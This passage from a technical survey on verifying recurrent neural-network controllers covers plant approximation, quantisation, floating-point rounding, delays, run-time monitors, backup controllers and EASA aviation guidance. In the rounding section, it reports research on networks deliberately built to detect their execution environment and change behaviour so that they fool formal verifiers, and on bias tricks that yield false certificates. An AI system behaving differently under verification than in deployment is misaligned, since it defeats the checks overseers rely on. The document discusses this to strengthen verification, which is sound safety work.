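The first term drives the gap towards zero, so if $|r|$ never exceeds $\eta$, the gap never exceeds $5\eta$. Bounding $r$ takes one check of a small tanh function over the square of possible outputs, without following any path. If the same $\eta$ holds for $x_2$ and is below 0.2, the network cannot leave that square. With $\eta = 0.01$, the paths would be at most 0.05 apart, and the formula would hold for the network with a margin of about 0.015.

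### The plant

In the 2019 pendulum study, Akintunde and colleagues trained a ReLU network to imitate the pendulum and used it as the plant. In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in their plants with piecewise-linear ones. They call the assumption of linear constraints "insignificant" because such approximations can be made arbitrarily accurate, but a proof about the original plant must account for the error in the approximation actually used. Neither study's account of its experiments gives an error bound or adds one to the model, so the proofs hold only for the approximations.

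How much an approximation of the plant matters depends on how much the plant amplifies small errors. Suppose the sine in the standard pendulum equations is replaced with straight segments 0.1 radians wide. The sine is then wrong by at most $0.1^2/8 = 0.00125$, which changes the velocity by up to 0.0009 radians per second at each step. A pendulum near the upright position amplifies these errors. Even with identical control inputs, the angle can be off by 0.002 radians after 8 steps, 0.03 after 20 and more than 1.5 after 40. The tightest limit in the 2019 study was 0.045 radians, so a proof that uses this approximation could carry over to the exact equations for 8 steps but not for 40.

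More generally, if one step of the loop multiplies an existing difference by at most $g$, and the model adds a new error of at most $\eta$ at each step, the difference after $k$ steps is at most

$$\eta\,\frac{g^k - 1}{g - 1}$$

For $g = 0.9$, this never exceeds $10\eta$. For $g = 1.2$, it is $26\eta$ after ten steps and about $45{,}000\eta$ after fifty.

Including the error in the model is usually better than subtracting it afterwards. The plant's next state becomes the model's prediction plus an unknown disturbance of size at most $\eta$, and the verifier proves the formula for every possible disturbance. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, do this for nonlinear equations. They train a ReLU network to approximate the equations, search for states where the error exceeds a chosen bound, retrain on those states, and repeat until the bound is proved. If the network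 with its disturbance is safe, so is the original system. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, compute such bounds with a parallel method. In a MILP, the disturbance adds a continuous variable for each state component at each step but no binary variables. It also widens the bounds on ReLU inputs, so more ReLUs become undetermined.

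Both methods compare the approximation with known equations. Only measurements can bound the difference between those equations and a machine with friction, play in its joints and ageing motors.

### The weights

A proof covers one particular set of weights, so any later training invalidates it, as does compressing the network to fit a small processor. If an engineer stores weights between −1 and 1 as 8-bit numbers, each weight can change by up to 0.0039. With 32 hidden values of size up to 1, the input to a neuron can then change by about 0.125 at a single step, and the altered hidden state feeds into the next step.

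The simple solution is to verify the compressed weights. A MILP solver can handle rounded weights like any others, but it needs extra constraints if the processor also rounds the activations to a few bits. If a proof already exists for the larger network, one can instead bound the difference between the two networks' outputs. The method of Mathiesen and colleagues also handles this case.

An engineer might train a ReLU network to imitate an LSTM, then verify the ReLU network. The proof covers the LSTM only if the verified model allows for the largest difference between the two networks' actions, over hidden states as well as observations. Deploying the ReLU network instead avoids this problem.

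### Rounding

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but processors round the result of nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect features of the environment they run in and change their behaviour in response. These networks fooled every verifier tested. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because it would still describe the ideal network rather than the deployed one.

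Those networks were designed to be malicious, but Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also tested ordinary image classifiers. He looked for false certificates, where a verifier using exact arithmetic certifies an image as robust but the running network classifies a nearby image differently. In single precision, he found them only for image changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. At 0.3, the usual size for handwritten digits, a search of the test images found none. He then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer, which changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic. In single precision, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had a counterexample.

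For a network from a trusted source, rounding is therefore probably a minor concern over a few steps, but recurrence could make it a larger one over many. If rounding adds an error of 0.000001 per step and $g$ is 1.2, the bound above reaches 0.045 after 50 steps and is too large to be useful after 100. If $g$ is 0.9, the bound stays below 0.00001 however many steps the network runs.

Murray's method keeps the guarantee for the ideal network and separately bounds how much rounding can change the output. It covers feedforward networks with activations that add no rounding error of their own, such as ReLU, but not tanh or sigmoid. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommends either modelling the rounding in the verifier or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

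### Time steps and delays

A simulator's time step can cause a larger error than the approximation of the plant. In the 2019 counterexample, three pushes to the left take the pendulum to −0.046 radians, just past the limit of 0.045. This matches the standard simulator, which uses 0.05-second steps. Solving the pendulum's differential equation accurately gives −0.035 radians after the same 0.15 seconds, which is within the limit. Since constant pushing to the left is the fastest way to make the pendulum fall left, no controller with those two forces could violate the limit by then.

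The same difference exists inside a continuous-time network, because the computer runs a solver and not the differential equation. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) uses the standard error bound for Euler's method, the simplest solver, whose error goes to zero as the time step shrinks. GAINS, the method in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023), instead verifies the solver's computation itself, for solvers that adjust their step size. For a set of inputs, it determines at each point whether the solver could increase, keep or reduce the step, and follows all the possibilities in a graph.

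The margin argument also covers the moments between samples when a formula is checked only at sampled times. A robot that moves at up to 2 metres per second and takes a sample every 0.1 seconds is never more than 0.1 metres from the nearest sampled position. If the formula's time intervals are whole numbers of steps, the continuous path's margin is at most 0.1 metres smaller than the sampled path's.

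Delay is more dangerous because it changes what the controller does. The cart from the fixed-horizon section starts between 0 and 1, and an invariant proved that it never goes below −0.1. Now suppose that every push takes effect one step late:

| Step | Position | Push the network requests | Push that takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
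| 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 4 | −0.625 | 0 | 0 |

The first push has not yet taken effect when the network computes its next output, so the network outputs a harder push, and the cart ends up far beyond the limit. The original proof remains correct for a cart without delay, but to cover the delayed cart, the model needs one more state variable that holds the pending push.

### Starting states, disturbances and missing requirements

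Resetting a controller's memory during a mission, for instance after a power failure, can put the system in a state that the proof doesn't cover, because the proof may not have paired an empty memory with the plant's current state. The starting set should include such pairs if they can occur. If it doesn't, the system needs a rule for what to do after a restart.

The model also needs a range for each disturbance. A proof that assumes wind of up to 5 metres per second doesn't cover a gust of 8, and the system can detect that gust only if it has a wind sensor. It helps to list each assumption with the sensor that would show when it fails. Assumptions that no sensor can check need a wider range.

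Margins do not protect against a missing requirement. A controller could satisfy every formula about a pendulum's angle while reversing the motor at every step until the motor wears out. Expressing a limit on reversals requires adding the previous action to the state. The best way to find such omissions is probably to review counterexamples and ordinary simulated runs with someone who operates the machine.

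### Recurrent controllers outside the laboratory

Small liquid networks are a natural comparison because their neurons follow differential equations like those of a CTRNN. In *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues steered a real car with a network of 19 such neurons. Convolutional layers first reduced each camera image to 32 features. In *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks* (2023), Chahine, Hasani and colleagues used liquid networks to fly drones towards a target, guided by camera images, including in surroundings unlike those in training.

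*Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a longer trial, in which a walking robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps. The robot's controller uses a recurrent network to combine joint measurements with terrain sensing, so that it can discount misleading terrain data in deep snow or tall grass.

| System | Recurrent part | Input | Duration | Assurance |
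|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 64 ReLU units | 5 numbers | 0.2 s | proof for a piecewise-linear plant |
| CTRNN cart-pole | 8 tanh neurons | 4 numbers | 2 s | enclosure from almost a single start |
| Car | 19 liquid neurons | camera images | road tests | driving tests and analysis of the network |
| Walking robot | recurrent encoder | joint sensors and terrain heights | about an hour | simulation and field tests |

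The main obstacle to verifying the car is the camera rather than the number of neurons, since the car's recurrent part is smaller than networks that researchers have already verified. Verifying the closed loop would require a model of every image the car could see from each position on the road, in any light and weather. A verifier could skip the convolutional layers and bound how much the steering changes when the 32 features vary within a range. This would be a useful check, but it would not show that the car stays in its lane, because it would not relate the features to the car's position on the road.

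A deployed system can run for far more time steps than a proof covers. At 50 decisions per second, the walking robot goes through 180,000 time steps in an hour. In the Lunar Lander experiment, the fastest exact method took 396 seconds for ten steps, and each extra step made it take about 1.5 times as long. If that growth continued, 50 steps, or one second of flight, would take about 180 years.

### Narrowing the difference

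#### Testing the model against the plant

A direct way to estimate $e$ is to run the real system and the model side by side from the same starting state and record the largest distance between them. If 688 random runs all stay within $e$, the sample-size formula for clean runs gives 99.9% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs exceed it. Each run takes time on real hardware, and the result applies only to the test conditions.

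If the model already includes a disturbance, the engineer can test it at every time step by checking whether the measured next state lies in the set that the model predicts from the current one. An hour of operation at 50 steps per second gives 180,000 checks, although neighbouring ones are far from independent. The checks can continue after deployment. A failed check means that the proof no longer applies, and the system can detect this before it violates the requirement.

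#### Checking the formula at run time

A run-time monitor evaluates the formula on the actual signal, which takes very little computing power. In tests by Quansah and Bonnah (2026), their tool SENTIL evaluated "x stays above 10 for the next 50 steps" along a signal of 100,000 samples in 8 milliseconds, while the established tool RTAMT took 280 milliseconds. SENTIL can also estimate the probability that the formula holds despite sensor noise, provided that calibration data describe the noise correctly.

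A monitor of past samples may report a collision only after it happens, so it is better to check predictions. Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, do this with sets of predicted states:

1. They simulate 1,500 runs and fit an ellipsoid around the states at each time step.
2. They simulate another 1,500 runs and count how many leave the ellipsoids. This gives an upper bound on the share of future runs that will leave them.
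3. For each atom, they find the lowest and highest values inside the ellipsoid, then combine these into a lower and an upper bound on the formula's margin.

If both bounds are positive, the formula holds for every run that stays inside the ellipsoids. If they have opposite signs, the result is undefined.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to rise above 0.85 metres within a second and stay there, never exceed 1.5 metres, and always keep either its speed or its rotation low. The margin was between 0.035 and 0.131. With 99.9999999% confidence, at most 9.12% of runs could leave the ellipsoids. The evaluation took 0.4 seconds, while sampling the margin directly took 6.6 seconds.

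The method saves work by reusing the ellipsoids when the formula changes. For one fixed formula, counting failures in simulation gives a much stronger bound. Krasowski and colleagues also simulated 150,000 quadrotor runs, and the margin was positive in all of them, which puts the probability of a violation below 0.014% at the same confidence level.

In the other test, two simulated ships met head-on. The formula described a threatening encounter, and the monitor predicted the other ship's movements over the next 2.5 seconds. Each evaluation took 82 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a ship but too slow to run before every action of a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds. Neither test involved a recurrent controller or a real vehicle. The guarantee assumes that operating conditions match the simulated ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems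 in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) addresses changing conditions by combining STL with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its error bounds as new data arrive.

#### A verified backup

A warning is useful only if the system can still act on it. One design gives control to a simpler, verified controller before the recurrent one can cause harm. The proof must show that, starting from every state in which this backup might take over, it keeps the system safe. The proof doesn't depend on the recurrent network, so the network can be any size.

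The delayed cart can use an even simpler form of this idea. Let $u_{t-1}$ be the push that is about to take effect, and limit the next push to

$$u_t \le p_t - u_{t-1} + 0.1$$

After both pushes, the cart is at $p_t - u_{t-1} - u_t$, which is at least −0.1. A push of 0 is always allowed, because the limit on the previous push ensured that $p_t - u_{t-1}$ is at least −0.1. In the failing run, the filter would reduce the second push from 0.75 to 0.6 and the third to 0, so the cart would stop exactly at −0.1. This argument proves safety for any network and for all time. However, the filter requires the delay and the position, and a position error of 0.05 would require tightening the limit by 0.05.

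The backup reduces performance. If its safe region is small, it will often take over when the network would have kept the system safe. A backup that only stops the robot also makes no progress toward the target, so "reach the target" remains unproved.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar switch while training a controller by imitation. It first uses GoTube to compute a tube enclosing the states that an expert controller visits. When the learner moves too far from the centre of the tube, the expert takes over, and it returns control only once the state is well inside again. Using separate thresholds for taking over and returning control prevents rapid switching. However, the expert is another trained network and the tube's confidence level was only 80%, so this is not a verified backup. The method also requires knowing how far into the task the robot is, because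 the tube changes with time.

#### A network designed for verification

The remaining option is to change the controller. A small ReLU network that reads a few calibrated measurements, uses fixed-point arithmetic and runs on a fixed schedule avoids many of the differences above, though it may perform worse or need extra sensors. If the system needs a camera, a separate vision system can estimate the position, and the proof can assume a maximum error for that estimate. The engineer then has to support this assumption with tests, but "the position is correct to within 0.2 metres" is much easier to test than "the car stays in its lane".

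### What a small proof is worth

Researchers who build these tools see small networks as a first step. Akintunde and colleagues describe their method as effective for "controllers of limited complexity" and suggest using its counterexamples to retrain the network. The counterexamples are useful even if the model doesn't cover the whole deployed system, because a failure in a simplified model is worth investigating and can be replayed on a better model in seconds. Exact results on small networks also help find errors in faster methods. Murray's experiments lend some support to this view, since in normally trained networks the difference between the ideal and the running network was negligible at the sizes that matter.

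Szász and colleagues, who take the opposite view of proofs about ideal networks, argue that the goal of verification is to guarantee the safety of deployed networks and that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of achieves it. Musau and Johnson pointed out in 2018 that real networks can have hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. The published closed-loop proofs also cover inputs, horizons and plants very different from those of deployed systems.

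The disagreement is partly about whether better tools will let proofs cover deployed systems. Between 2019 and 2025, the five-step Lunar Lander check became about 170 times as fast. But if each further step multiplies the time by 1.5, that speedup adds only about 12 steps, so faster exact search alone is unlikely to cover an hour of operation. Invariants, filters and backups are more promising because they need a proof about only one step or a short recovery. For a deployed recurrent controller, a small proof about the filter will usually be more useful than a large proof about the network.

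### What aviation guidance asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out its expectations in the *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024). Level 1 systems assist a human, and Level 2 systems can act under a human's full oversight. The paper isn't binding, but it tells applicants what evidence to prepare. Several of its objectives concern the differences discussed above:

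| Objective | What the applicant should do | What this means for a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| LM-06 | assess the effect of changes such as pruning and quantisation | verify the final weights |
| LM-12 | verify stability under input fluctuations across the whole operating domain | include the hidden states that can occur there |
| LM-13 | verify robustness in adverse conditions, including unfamiliar and adversarial inputs | test sequences, not just single inputs |
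| IMP-06 | verify that conversion to the target system preserves the model's properties | allow for errors that build up over time |
| IMP-07 | assess differences between the training and target platforms | compare libraries, rounding and solver steps |

The last column is an interpretation, not EASA's wording. For robustness, EASA calls formal methods promising but says current ones appear "limited to local evaluations". It suggests using MILP solvers to find adversarial inputs for retraining. EASA is firmer about the conversion step, where it expects specific methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary. So a proof that the ideal network is safe would not be enough without evidence that the converted network has the same properties.

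EASA also limits where applicants may use machine learning. Aviation ranks components by the harm their failure could cause, with A as the most critical level. At first, EASA will accept supervised learning only below level B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. The concept paper leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to a later update. That excludes the controllers in the pendulum and Lunar Lander studies. A controller trained to imitate recorded examples would count as supervised learning.

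EASA is preparing formal rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that the current phase of this work runs until 2027 and includes guidance for more autonomous systems.
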